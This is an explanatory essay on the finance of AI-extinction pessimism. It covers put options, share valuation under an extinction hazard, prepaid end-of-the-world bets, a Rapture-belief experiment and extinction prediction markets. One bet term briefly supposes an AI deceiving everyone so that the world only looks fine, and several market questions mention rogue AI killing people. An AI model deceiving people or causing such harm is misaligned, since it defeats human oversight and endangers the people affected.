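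Investors may also have a selfish reason to ignore the possible collapse of civilisation, as the investor Peter Thiel argues in an essay summarised by the blogger jacksonw. A fund manager who prices in collapse looks foolish as long as it doesn't happen, and gets no credit if it does. If enough investors think this way, worry about collapse can be widespread without lowering share prices.

### How a normal share price can hide a large danger

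Even investors who fully account for extinction might pay ordinary prices for shares. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, answered Cowen in autumn 2026 with a calculation he calls a "doomer DCF". Discounted cash flow (DCF) is the standard way to value a company by adding up its future earnings and counting distant ones for less. Shapira's calculation values the S&P 500 at 20 times its forecast earnings, which is where it was trading.

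A simple version shows how this can happen. Suppose a company pays out everything it earns, and its earnings grow at a rate *g* for as long as the world lasts. Investors require a return *r*. Each year there is a hazard *h* of extinction, after which the shareholders get nothing. The wait and the hazard both reduce what a future year's earnings are worth today, and growth increases it. Adding up all the years gives

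price ÷ earnings = 1 / (*r* + *h* − *g*),

as long as *r* + *h* is larger than *g*. With hypothetical numbers:

| Required return | Hazard | Growth | Price ÷ earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0% | 2% | 20 |
| 7% | 10% | 12% | 20 |
| 7% | 10% | 2% | 6.7 |

The first row describes a safe and rather dull world. In the second, humanity has a little over a one-in-three chance of surviving ten years, but shares cost the same. An observer who sees a ratio of 20 cannot tell which world investors think they live in.

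The third row shows the crash Cowen has in mind. If investors in the first world suddenly see the danger and their other expectations stay the same, shares lose two thirds of their value. But news that makes people more afraid of AI is often also news that AI is more capable, which raises the growth they expect. If fear and expected growth rise together, the price stays where it is. A put would pay if investors became more afraid without becoming more hopeful about profits, for example after a serious accident or a government ban on a product they had been counting on.

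The second row is less realistic than it looks. Roughly a fifth of its value comes from earnings more than thirty years away, which the world has about a one in twenty chance of reaching, and by then the company's earnings would have to be more than thirty times as large. Still, the calculation weakens Cowen's claim, in Marginal Revolution, that market prices offer the pessimists "basically" no support and that this ought to embarrass them. Share prices don't support the pessimists, but they are also weak evidence against them. Shapira is less confident about interest rates, where he concedes the point to Cowen.

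### The end times portfolio

In November 2024, the blog Model Thinking considered the same problem from the pessimist's side in a post called *The end times portfolio is long*, which *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces at length. In the post's model, an investor chooses among a safe bond, an AI share and a non-AI share, and her estimate of the probability of doom should not change the mix.

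The reason is easiest to see with one kind of share. A standard result in finance says that the best fraction of wealth to hold in shares is

(*μ* − *r*) / (*η* × *σ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return on shares, *r* is now the interest rate on bonds, *σ* measures how much share returns vary and *η* how much the investor dislikes risk. If shares return 7%, bonds 2%, *σ* is 20% and *η* is 2.5, she should keep half her money in shares. The hazard rate does not appear in the formula. Extinction would wipe out her bonds as thoroughly as her shares, so fear of it is no reason to swap one for the other.

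A pessimist's belief should change how much she spends. When *η* is 1, the fraction of her wealth she should spend each year equals her ordinary impatience plus the hazard rate. Someone who would normally spend 2% of her wealth a year should spend 12% if she comes to believe in a 10% hazard. In the model, the hazard has much less effect on spending for people who dislike risk more. So a pessimist's spending and pension contributions are probably better evidence of inconsistency than her choice of shares, although a cautious person may barely change either of them.

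The model assumes that the average return on shares and their variability stay constant, which leaves out the crash that Cowen expects before a catastrophe. If each year brings an extra 10% chance that shares lose half their value, the expected return falls from 7% to about 1.3%, which is worse than the bond, and a short position becomes optimal under the same formula. The threshold is a yearly chance of just under 9%, or about one additional halving of the stock market every eleven years. Expecting crashes that often is a strong belief, and someone could be very worried about extinction without holding it.

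### What the puts cost

Buying puts every year makes sense for someone who does not expect to lose money on them on average, or who would particularly need the money in a crash. Suppose a share index stands at $100, and a put giving the right to sell it at $70 in a year costs 50 cents. If the index is at $60 after a year, the put is worth $10, or twenty times its price. If the index is at $72, the put is worth nothing, even though the index has fallen by more than a quarter. The put also pays nothing if the crash comes a month after it expires.

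Let *p* be the yearly chance of a crash that the puts would catch, and *M* the number of times the holder gets her money back when it happens. She spends a dollar a year and expects to receive *p* × *M* dollars, so she breaks even when

*p* × *M* = 1.

If put options pay 20 times their annual premium in a crash, a buyer needs a 5% chance of a crash each year to break even on average. A buyer who spends $5,000 a year would collect $100,000 in the crash, enough to cover twenty years of premiums.

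The *p* in this formula is the chance of a crash that the buyer can trade on, which can differ greatly from the chance of extinction. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 10% a year but thinks only one such catastrophe in five would crash the market in time for her to sell. If she expects no other crashes, her *p* is 2%, and at a multiple of 20 she expects to get back 40 cents for each dollar she spends on puts. A sceptic who dismisses the risk of extinction but sees a 6% yearly chance that the AI boom will end in a crash expects to get back $1.20. On these numbers, only the sceptic should buy the puts.

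Some real people share the neighbour's fear of a crash. The economist Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, warns that AI is about to bring down the S&P 500, perhaps without a recovery in his readers' lifetimes. He wrote on 1 November, when the Nasdaq index had fallen 8% from its 6 October peak. Such a crash would pay anyone holding puts, whether they feared a bubble or extinction, so a payout would be poor evidence that those who feared extinction were right.

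Not knowing the date makes the puts harder to justify. Someone who expects a 20% chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years, spread evenly, has a yearly hazard of about 1.1%. Even if every catastrophe came with a crash she could trade on, the puts would have to pay about 90 times their price for her to break even. If only half of them did, the puts would have to pay about 180 times their price. The required multiples are lower if the danger is concentrated in the next few years, so a pessimist who says it is has less of an excuse for not buying puts.

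In the note to Marginal Revolution, Cowen replies to worries about cost by saying that shorting is hard because the world isn't going to end. In August he added that a pessimist who turns out to be wrong can consider the puts a mistaken insurance policy. But people who are right also lose money if they bet too early. thezvi gives the example of someone who predicts in 2001 that there will be a housing bubble some time between 2006 and 2010. Shorting housing immediately would have been a mistake. In *The Big Short*, the story of the investors who bet against the American housing market before 2008, the leading short seller nearly goes broke because he moves too soon.

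The comparison with insurance is also shaky. As thezvi points out, a homeowner needs money more after a fire, but a pessimist will need it less after doom. The comparison is fair if the crash comes years before the end, when the pessimist might well have lost her job and be glad of $100,000, but not if it comes only a week before.

Some of Cowen's critics say that markets are bad at pricing unusual long-term risks. He answers in Marginal Revolution that this is all the more reason to buy puts. That follows if the market underestimates the chance of a crash, because puts will then be underpriced, but not if it underestimates only the chance of sudden extinction, because puts would not pay out in that event.

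An investor waiting for a crisis could instead hold a fund that bets on rising volatility, but these funds usually lose money in calm periods. The best-known measure of volatility, the VIX, uses option prices to estimate how much the S&P 500 will move over the next month, and it tends to rise sharply in a crisis. Nobody can buy the VIX itself, so the funds hold futures, which are contracts on its level at a later date. As each contract nears expiry, the fund sells it and buys a later one. In calm periods the later one usually costs more, and its price tends to fall towards the current level of the VIX as its own expiry approaches. A fund that loses 3.75% a month in this way is down 90% after five years, and would then have to rise tenfold for an early buyer to break even.

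Timing matters too, because options cost more when traders already expect trouble. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Cboe S&P 500 Dispersion Index, which uses option prices to measure how far apart traders expect individual shares to move, was near its record high. This suggests puts on single AI companies were expensive. Puts on the whole index may have been better value, since large moves by individual companies partly cancel out when they go in different directions.

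A rich pessimist could ask a bank for a custom contract. Strange Loop Canon describes an "AI Collapse Linked Note", or a swap with no end date that pays when a defined event occurs, and suggests that a bank would write one for a customer with a few million dollars. Such a contract might solve the problem of expiry dates, but it would be complicated and expensive, and the buyer would have to trust the bank to survive the collapse.

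Smaller harms are easier to trade on than extinction. Besides cyber-security shares such as CrowdStrike, the Hindustan Times column considers trades based on the likely victims of AI-enabled hacking. Attackers often target health care, finance, telecoms and transport, and small and medium-sized firms are easier targets than large ones, so the column suggests credit-default swaps on regional banks, though it warns that such strategies are untested. People who say that AI will soon cause a wave of bank fraud have less excuse for not holding a position that would gain from it than people who say that AI will kill everyone.

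### Does refusing to trade show disbelief?

Cowen's fourth premise, that few worriers buy puts, rests on his own conversations and reading. He names one exception, the writer Aella, who he thinks is in essence short the market. thezvi says there are many such cases and offers himself as one. In 2021 he took out a large thirty-year mortgage at a fixed 2.5%, partly because of what he expected from AI. A borrower with a fixed rate gains when interest rates rise, so the mortgage is an implicit short position of the kind that Cowen says reveals a person's "true soul". Nobody in the exchange offers a survey, but it would be surprising if many people who worry about AI spent $5,000 a year on puts.

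If the premise is true, how much we learn from someone holding no puts depends on how often sincere pessimists would buy them. Suppose that 98% of people who only pretend to be worried hold no puts, and that 90% of sincere pessimists hold none either, because they think puts are overpriced or never get round to buying them. An observer who thought someone was equally likely to be sincere or pretending should then raise the chance that she is pretending only from 50% to 52% on learning that she holds none. If only 30% of sincere pessimists would hold none, the observer should raise it to 77%. Cowen's inference needs something like the second case, so the earlier premises about warning, falling prices and cost must be both true and obvious to the people he is judging.

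Tabarrok's description of a bet as "a tax on bullshit" has the same limitation. A good tax of this kind must also leave honest people no worse off by their own estimates, as a bet on the exact claim in dispute does. Buying puts every year takes money from the bluffer, but also from the sincere pessimist who expects a sudden end, or a long boom first. Someone who thinks AI is a bubble expects to profit from the puts.

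Worriers' lack of curiosity about how to short the market is better evidence for Cowen's case than their failure to do it. He writes in Marginal Revolution that he has never heard a worrier promise to study finance, look for a workable short position, and come back disappointed if there isn't one. Nor has anyone told him that they will wait until AI can explain how to short the market and then do it, which he finds odd in people who expect AI to be powerful enough to destroy us. This is a fair criticism of people who dismiss the question in one line, and some of his ten answers deserve it.

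Not buying puts is still weak evidence about what someone believes. thezvi asks whether puts are a better investment than trying to stop the catastrophe, and a sincere pessimist who thinks she can affect the outcome could plausibly answer no. People are also careless with money in ways that reveal little about their opinions. Cowen's challenge is strongest against someone who predicts a visible, market-shaking AI disaster within two or three years, has savings to spare, has looked up the price of a put, and still doesn't buy one. Someone who expects AI to make shareholders rich until just before it kills them can decline to buy puts without contradicting herself.

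## Bets in which the pessimist is paid first

If a contract that pays after extinction is worth nothing to its buyer, a promise to pay after extinction costs its seller nothing. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason University, bets with pessimists by making them the sellers. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes the method as the optimist prepaying the pessimist:

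1. The optimist pays the pessimist a sum *x* now.
2. The pessimist spends it while there is still something to spend it on.
3. If people are still alive after *T* years, she repays a larger sum *X*, which normally rises with inflation.
4. If everyone is dead, nobody can ask for the money.

This also means that nobody has to rule on whether humanity has gone extinct, because if anyone is alive to collect, it hasn't. But the optimist has to trust the pessimist for years before being repaid.

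### The break-even probability

Let *r* be the real interest rate and *p* the pessimist's probability that humanity will be extinct by the repayment date. Assume for now that *r* also measures her own patience. If she were certain to survive, she would then consider *x* dollars today exactly as good as *x*(1 + *r*)^*T* dollars on the repayment date. She expects to repay (1 − *p*)*X*, since she pays only if the world survives. The bet is fair by her own estimate when the two are equal:

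*x*(1 + *r*)^*T* = (1 − *p*)*X*

so that

*p* = 1 − *x*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *X*.

If she thinks extinction is more likely than this, she should accept. The bet also has an implied interest rate, the rate at which *x* would grow into *X* over *T* years. The table gives the terms of three such bets.

| Bet | Paid now | Repaid if people survive | Term | Implied real rate | Break-even *p* at *r* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
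| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3 years 8 months | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% | 46% |

All three repayments rise with inflation. The break-even probabilities are fairly close because every pessimist promised to repay double, but the shorter bets require belief in a much higher annual risk. A 35% probability over 13 years is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of about 3.3% a year, while 46% in under four years is equivalent to about 16% a year.

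### The three bets

Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted the terms of the 2017 bet, which Caplan published. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on 1 January 2030, even if machines rule permanently over them. The break-even probability of 35% is therefore a probability of extinction, and someone who gave 5% to extinction and 20% to machine rule should compare the 35% with her 5%. Yudkowsky also has to pay if the world only looks fine because an AI has deceived everyone.

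Yudkowsky warned in a comment under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part, so it may not mean that he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 35%. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one on the Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol and one on the American presidential election, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to keep the world alive until 2030.

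Another commenter described an earlier bet with Yudkowsky on much more revealing terms. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky would owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI that was not aligned with human interests and the world survived. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1%.

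The largest bet is between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that he had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to prefer animal welfare. He looked for someone very worried about AI to bet with so that he could increase his donations to animals. Grilo's €10,000 went to PauseAI on Colbourn's behalf. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses in January 2028. The cause of death doesn't matter, so nothing would be owed if an asteroid strike killed Colbourn and all his heirs.

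Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn had said that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom. In the discussion under the post, Colbourn gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay, close to the break-even point. Grilo thought Colbourn's median date for extinction fell slightly after January 2028, and that Colbourn should therefore expect to lose a little.

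Caplan's 2026 bet with Colbourn uses the same terms as his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky, except that Colbourn promised to double Caplan's money in under four years instead of thirteen. Caplan points out that pessimists should consider it a better deal than the original, because AI has progressed faster since then than most people expected. Nobody else took his offer in the nine years between the two bets.

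### What the optimist is betting on

Caplan sees the 2017 bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. At that rate, he could have turned $100 into an inflation-adjusted $200 by 2030 without the bet. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

Caplan's own probability of extinction doesn't affect this calculation. If he had bought a bond with the $100, extinction would have made it worthless too, so he only has to compare the bond with the bet in futures where he survives. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could sensibly take Caplan's side, provided they would otherwise have saved the money. Several people who offered to bet against Colbourn after Grilo's post were worried about AI themselves. Colbourn would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI development to accelerate, because he thought a bet against someone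 dismissive would better advertise his views.

The optimist does have to worry about default. Let *d* be the chance that the pessimist fails to pay even though the world has survived. The optimist gains from the bet if (1 − *d*)*X* is more than *x*(1 + *r*)^*T*, the sum he could have earned elsewhere. His break-even value for *d* is 1 − *x*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *X*, the same expression as the pessimist's break-even value for *p*. At a 2% interest rate, Caplan gains from the 2017 bet if the chance of default is below 35%.

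Grilo did this calculation with the 5% a year that he expected from shares. Shares would have multiplied his €10,000 by about 1.2, and the bet promised to double it, so he needed to recover at least 60% of the promised repayment on average. He expected to recover 90%. In his case, the expected 10% shortfall in repayment mattered far more than the one-in-ten-million risk of extinction.

Putting the two sides together gives a simple condition. If both people use the same interest rate, there are terms that suit them both only if

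*p* > *d*,

that is, only if the pessimist's estimate of extinction is higher than the optimist's estimate that she will default. This makes the method useless for moderate pessimists. Take someone who gives extinction a 10% chance over the next four years and is offered $250 now. At 2% interest she should agree to repay up to $301. An optimist certain of repayment would accept anything above $271. If he suspects a 10% chance of default, he also needs $301, and there is no bet to make.

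The fear of default is reasonable because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post noted that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness probably depended on how devoted he was to his thesis. Another thought the bet's value depended mainly on whether both parties, or their estates, would remember and bother to settle in 2030.

The bets deal with ordinary deaths by naming heirs. Otherwise, a childless 85-year-old who expected to die within four years might accept Caplan's money with no opinion about AI. Under the 2017 terms, Caplan's heirs can collect, but Yudkowsky's heir owes the money only after inheriting more than $200 from him. Grilo's terms bind any surviving heir of Colbourn's. These clauses help only if the heir knows about the bet and feels bound by it.

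### Loans and locked-up money

In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought that, apart from the publicity, it was just a loan.

This is a serious problem for the break-even formula, which assumed that the pessimist had no better way to get the money. If she can borrow for the same term at a lower rate than the bet implies, she should take the loan instead, even if she is certain of doom. If she wants to borrow anyway and the bet is her cheapest source of credit, she should accept it even if she thinks AI is harmless. For someone who can borrow freely, the choice to accept or refuse a pay-first bet shows how her borrowing rate compares with the rate the bet implies. Zvi Mowshowitz's mortgage at a fixed 2.5% was a far better deal than any of the three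 bets.

Colbourn couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Over the term of Grilo's bet, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%. Both are less than the €20,000, before inflation, that he promised, though with the loan he could have lost his collateral if the price of cryptocurrency fell. Financially, he probably chose the worse option, as one commenter told him.

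The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen objects that the arrangement gives neither side a sensible incentive to bet. If the pessimist spends the money, the optimist has no reason to expect it back. If she sets aside enough to repay him, she locks up more than she received and so gets no benefit before the world ends.

The figures for the 2017 bet support his point. To be sure of having $200 in 2030, a bettor would have had to put about $155 into a safe account paying 2% above inflation. She would have received only $100 from the optimist, leaving her with $55 less to spend before the world ended. If the world survived, she would also have been poorer, because she would have paid $200 in 2030 for $100 that would have grown to only $129 in the same account. The same is true of any fully secured bet whose implied rate is above the ordinary interest rate, and the optimist has no reason to offer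 a lower one. The pessimist can't profit from such a bet, however likely extinction is. Commenters on Grilo's post report that Yudkowsky has made much the same argument to Colbourn, despite having accepted Caplan's $100.

The pessimist can avoid this by promising something she could not have spent before the end, such as her future wages. She might also pledge savings that she means to keep in case the world survives. Colbourn planned to keep about half his wealth because he gave humanity roughly even odds of lasting more than five years, and he could sell a rental house if necessary. Pledging the house does not reduce what he can spend before the end. But if he has other savings he can easily draw on, using them is still cheaper than taking the bet.

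Making such a pledge binding is also difficult. Colbourn had offered to bet up to $250,000, and several people were interested, some on condition that he secure the bet against a building. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that such a contract would probably be unenforceable. A trusted third party could hold the money, but that would tie it up. A self-executing contract in cryptocurrency would need far more collateral than the sum at stake, in case the currency fell in price. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved, though he accepted that strangers couldn't be expected to take his word.

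Colbourn's main reply to the financial criticism was that he wanted the money for campaigning. He thought a sum given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028, and that the bet would be worthwhile if the attention it drew persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. This answers Lermen on the question of benefit, because money spent on trying to prevent extinction can be useful without buying any pleasure in the last days.

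It also makes the bet nearly useless for measuring his probability. Let *m* be the number of times more valuable a euro is to the pessimist now than the formula assumed. The break-even probability becomes

*p* = 1 − *mx*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *X*.

With *m* = 2 and Grilo's terms, it is below zero, so Colbourn should accept the bet regardless of what he thinks of the odds. He also had reason to accept regardless of the odds because he expected his investments to more than double over the period if the world survived, which would make a loan that only doubled cheap. The bet is still good evidence that he is sincere, because hardly anyone would value PauseAI's work so highly without believing in the danger. One commenter thought that making losing bets for publicity and presenting them as statements of belief was slightly harmful, because it makes bets in general harder to interpret.

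### Should a sincere pessimist borrow heavily?

When he announced his bet with Colbourn, Caplan added that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

Whether they should depends on how likely they think extinction is, and how soon. For a borrower who expects to repay only if the world survives, a yearly hazard *h* reduces the effective cost of a loan. At a real interest rate *b*, each dollar she owes grows to 1 + *b* dollars after a year, but she expects to be around to owe it with probability 1 − *h*. Her effective rate is therefore (1 + *b*)(1 − *h*) − 1. For a loan at 6%:

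| Belief | Yearly hazard | Effective rate on a 6% loan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction in 10 years | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 50% chance in 10 years | 6.7% | −1.1% |
| 90% chance in 5 years | 36.9% | −33% |

Caplan has a good point about the person in the last row. If she cares mainly about her own enjoyment and banks will lend to her, she should be heavily in debt, and it would be hard to explain why she doesn't want to borrow. By her own estimate, the person in the middle row can borrow almost for free, but she still has a 50% chance of being alive when the debt comes due.

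For someone who gives extinction a 10% chance, a 6% loan is effectively a loan at about 5%. Few people would change their lives for that discount. If she borrowed $100,000 and repaid it all after ten years, she would, by her own estimate, have a 90% chance of owing $179,000. A more sensible response is to save a little less. In the model behind the end times portfolio, someone of ordinary caution who usually spends 2% of her wealth each year would spend about 3%, which on savings of $500,000 is an extra $5,000 a year. She doesn't need to borrow to do this, and Caplan would be unlikely to notice the change.

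Ordinary loans also suit the pessimist badly, because the borrower has to repay them gradually. The annual payment on a ten-year loan of $100,000 at 6% is about $13,600. If the world ended just after the fifth payment, the borrower would already have repaid about $68,000. A bet with a single repayment at the end avoids this problem, so a pessimist might reasonably pay a somewhat higher rate for it.

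A pessimist may also have better uses for her time and credit than luxury. Bankruptcy would make it harder for her to campaign or do research if the end came later than she expected. When a commenter argued that someone who believed in imminent doom would be irrational to honour a bet like Grilo's, Colbourn replied that people grabbing short-term gains at everyone's expense had caused the danger. Lermen would rather see pessimists bet on protective policies. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan bets on whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044.

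### The Rapture of May 2011

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, gave economists a chance to test apocalyptic belief with real money when he predicted that the Rapture would occur on 21 May 2011. God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until its destruction on 21 October. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. If the prediction was right, believers would have no use for money after 21 May, whether they were saved or left behind.

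Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, approached followers outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on the two Sundays before the last weekend. For comparison, they recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, who also believe that Christ will return soon but hold that nobody can know the date. The final sample had 23 people from Family Radio and 29 Adventists, after the researchers excluded two observers who were not members and a mother and daughter who had talked during the experiment.

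Each participant chose between a cheque for $5 that day and a larger one that could be cashed four weeks later. On a sheet listing 50 amounts from $1 to $500, they circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. A coin toss, or four tosses for some participants, decided whether the choice would count. If the choice counted, the researchers drew one of the amounts from a bag. Someone who had circled that amount received it in four weeks, and anyone else got $5 immediately. Participants had no reason to overstate the amount they required, because their answers affected only whether they took the amount drawn, not how large it was.

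The median Adventist was willing to wait four weeks for $7 instead of taking $5 now. All but one of the Family Radio members refused to wait even for $500, and the exception wanted $200. If believers are as patient as Adventists, refusing $500 means they put the chance of the world continuing at no more than 7/500, or 1.4%. The researchers conclude that the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture, which matches what most followers said in the survey. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) took the result as a sign that such groups "really mean it", at least in an experiment.

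The design is a pay-first bet with the worst problems removed. The believer gives up a later payment instead of repaying money, so she cannot default and nobody has to lock up money. The researchers also measured impatience in a comparison group of Adventists instead of assuming an interest rate. This was wise, because the Adventists' median choice implies a return of 40% in four weeks, and anyone that impatient would accept all three of the AI bets without fearing AI.

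The stakes were modest, and ethics rules prevented the researchers from offering sums large enough to seem coercive. If the choice counted, a participant willing to wait for any amount above $5 would have received about $79 on average. The choice had a 6% chance of counting in half the design and a 50% chance in the other half, so a sceptic posing as a believer gave up a little over $4 on average in the first half and about $37 in the second. The believers chose the same way in both. About half the people approached declined after reading the consent form, and some objected that taking part resembled gambling or working on the Sabbath. These refusals may have removed the strictest believers rather than the doubters.

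Because the answers were private, followers could not have been showing off to other members, but they might still have worried about what God would think. In the researchers' model, people adopt complete faith because salvation requires it. A follower with private doubts could have refused the $500 because accepting it felt like a betrayal, much as Mr Smith would not bet on his wife's death. The experiment is strong evidence that followers were sincerely committed, but somewhat weaker evidence for the exact figure of 98.6%.

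Not all sincere believers behaved as Caplan's argument would predict. Some told the researchers they were making financial decisions in anticipation of the date, and newspapers reported people emptying bank accounts and winding down businesses. But WHYY's *End-of-the-world believers try to convince skeptics* describes a believer named Brown who was still running his personal fitness business days before the predicted end. He said the Bible told him to carry on with his duties until Christ came, so an observer who took his work as a sign of doubt would have been wrong.

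Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) say in *The economics of faith* that, to their knowledge, nobody had used financial incentives to elicit religious beliefs before. The method gave such a clear result because the followers were nearly certain of their prediction, which was for a specific day. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction over the next ten years gives it, on average, a chance of less than 0.1% every four weeks. If she were otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, that risk would raise the minimum she would accept in four weeks, instead of $5 today, from $7 by less than a cent. Over ten years, at 2% interest, it would raise her minimum from $6.10 to $6.77. To detect that difference, a researcher would have to know her ordinary impatience to within about one percentage point a year.

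## Prediction-market prices on human extinction

A pay-first bet shows the terms two people will accept, while a prediction market can pool the opinions of everyone who trades. Several sites have asked their users about human extinction. Manifold runs a market in mana, a play currency. Metaculus runs something closer to a poll, in which forecasters state a probability without staking anything and earn points for accuracy when the question resolves. Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people trade with real money.

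### What the questions ask

Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves to "no" if at least one human is alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030. It uses Metaculus's definition of a human: a biological creature that descends from the people of about 2000 through a chain of live births, or that could have viable offspring with them. Minds running on computers don't count. A trader noticed that this gives "yes" holders one way to collect. If everyone had moved into a computer by 2030, the question would resolve to "yes" and the winners could still use their mana.

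Another trader remarked that this question had a lower probability than Manifold's question on extinction caused by AI, although AI is only one of the possible causes. The trader attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific scenario more likely than the general event that includes it.

Metaculus forecasts don't fit together well either. A commenter on the same Manifold page, writing about seven years before the deadline, multiplied five of them:

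- 50% for a weak form of human-level AI by the start of 2027
- 48% for superintelligence within three years of that
- 50% for a bad transition to a world with superintelligence
- 75% that an AI catastrophe which killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill at least 95%
- 40% that extinction would follow a loss of 95%

The product is 3.6% by about 2030, whereas Metaculus's direct forecast of extinction was 1.4% for the whole period to 2100. The commenter admitted that the multiplication was rough, and the result is also sensitive to its inputs. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports 50% for what seems to be the fourth question, and substituting that one figure would cut the product to 2.4%.

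Part of the gap may come from how Metaculus rewards its forecasters. Metaculus can score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but it can award points on the direct question about extinction only if humans survive, so a forecaster who said 0.1% will always score better than one who said 10%. Only a scoring rule that doesn't require knowing the outcome could change that.

Some Manifold questions cover disasters that would leave most traders alive. *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to occur within three months. A commenter thought most such disasters would kill everyone, and that "yes" could therefore pay out only if AI killed half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement". Another question, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths, has a lower threshold but oddly excludes incidents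 in which the AI's operators knew of the risks and ignored them.

The table adds two more questions, whose prices were listed on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. It also adds a Metaculus forecast of extinction conditional on whether OpenAI solves alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend) by mid-2027.

| Question | Site | Date of value | Value | Could someone who said "yes" live to benefit? |
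|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | Manifold | September 2024 | 7% | No |
| The same, but cancelled in 2027 | Manifold | September 2024 | 12% | No |
| Human extinction by 2100 (conditional) | Metaculus | December 2024 | 1% | No |
| AI kills over 5% of humans before 2030 | Manifold | March 2025 | 5% | If she is among the survivors |
| Rogue AI causes a million deaths before 2030 | Manifold | February 2026 | 3% | Almost certainly |

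These values are too old to describe current opinion, and some rest on very little trading. Seven people had traded on the 5% question and eight on the question about a million deaths. *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, warns that many are illiquid, so a small trade can move the price a lot. The list includes a question about whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the applicable markets correctly.

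### Why only "no" pays

Suppose "yes" on extinction trades at 7 cents and "no" at 93. If humanity survives, "no" pays a dollar and the buyer of "yes" loses 7 cents. If humanity goes extinct, the buyer of "no" loses 93 cents that she could no longer have spent, and the buyer of "yes" wins a dollar that she can't collect. "No" is therefore the only side worth holding to the end, even if both traders agree that extinction is 90% likely.

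Trading therefore corrects the price in only one direction. People who find an extinction contract too expensive can profit by selling it, but nobody has a reason to buy one that is too cheap. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post, concludes that Manifold's extinction prices "trade more like opinion polls". It adds that buying "no" isn't very attractive either, because the wait is long and other bets offer a better annual return.

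### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys "no" when "yes" costs *q* pays 1 − *q* and receives $1 after *T* years. Suppose the exchange pays no interest and the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere. "No" is the better investment only if

(1 − *q*) × 1.04^*T* < 1,

which means

*q* > 1 − 1.04^(−*T*).

The threshold price for selling "yes" does not depend on the probability of extinction, because extinction would ruin the other investment too. It is therefore the same for a sceptic and a convinced pessimist, at about 4 cents for a one-year contract, 32 cents for a ten-year contract and 94 cents for a contract that runs from 2027 to 2100. Below the threshold, nobody can do better by selling "yes" and waiting than by holding the other investment, even if every trader considers extinction impossible.

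Waiting for a payout also makes the prices of ordinary events less precise guides to their probability. The table compares extinction with an event that everyone agrees has a 10% chance and that doesn't change what money is worth.

| Years to wait | 10% event: "yes" is worth buying below | 10% event: "yes" is worth selling above | Extinction: "yes" is worth selling above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 cents | 13.5 cents | 3.8 cents |
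| 3 | 8.9 cents | 20.0 cents | 11.1 cents |
| 5 | 8.2 cents | 26.0 cents | 17.8 cents |
| 10 | 6.8 cents | 39.2 cents | 32.4 cents |

The price of a ten-year contract on the ordinary event could be anywhere between about 7 and 39 cents without giving anyone who plans to hold the contract a reason to trade, while the equivalent range for extinction starts at zero.

Manifold's market stood at 7% in September 2024 with a little over five years left, which puts the threshold at about 19 cents. Buying "No" at 93 cents would have returned about 1.4% a year. In a real-money market that paid no interest on stakes, the price could therefore be 7% even if every trader thought AI had no chance of killing everyone. The comparison is inexact because mana can't go into a savings account, but Manifold traders can bet it on other questions, many of which resolve sooner.

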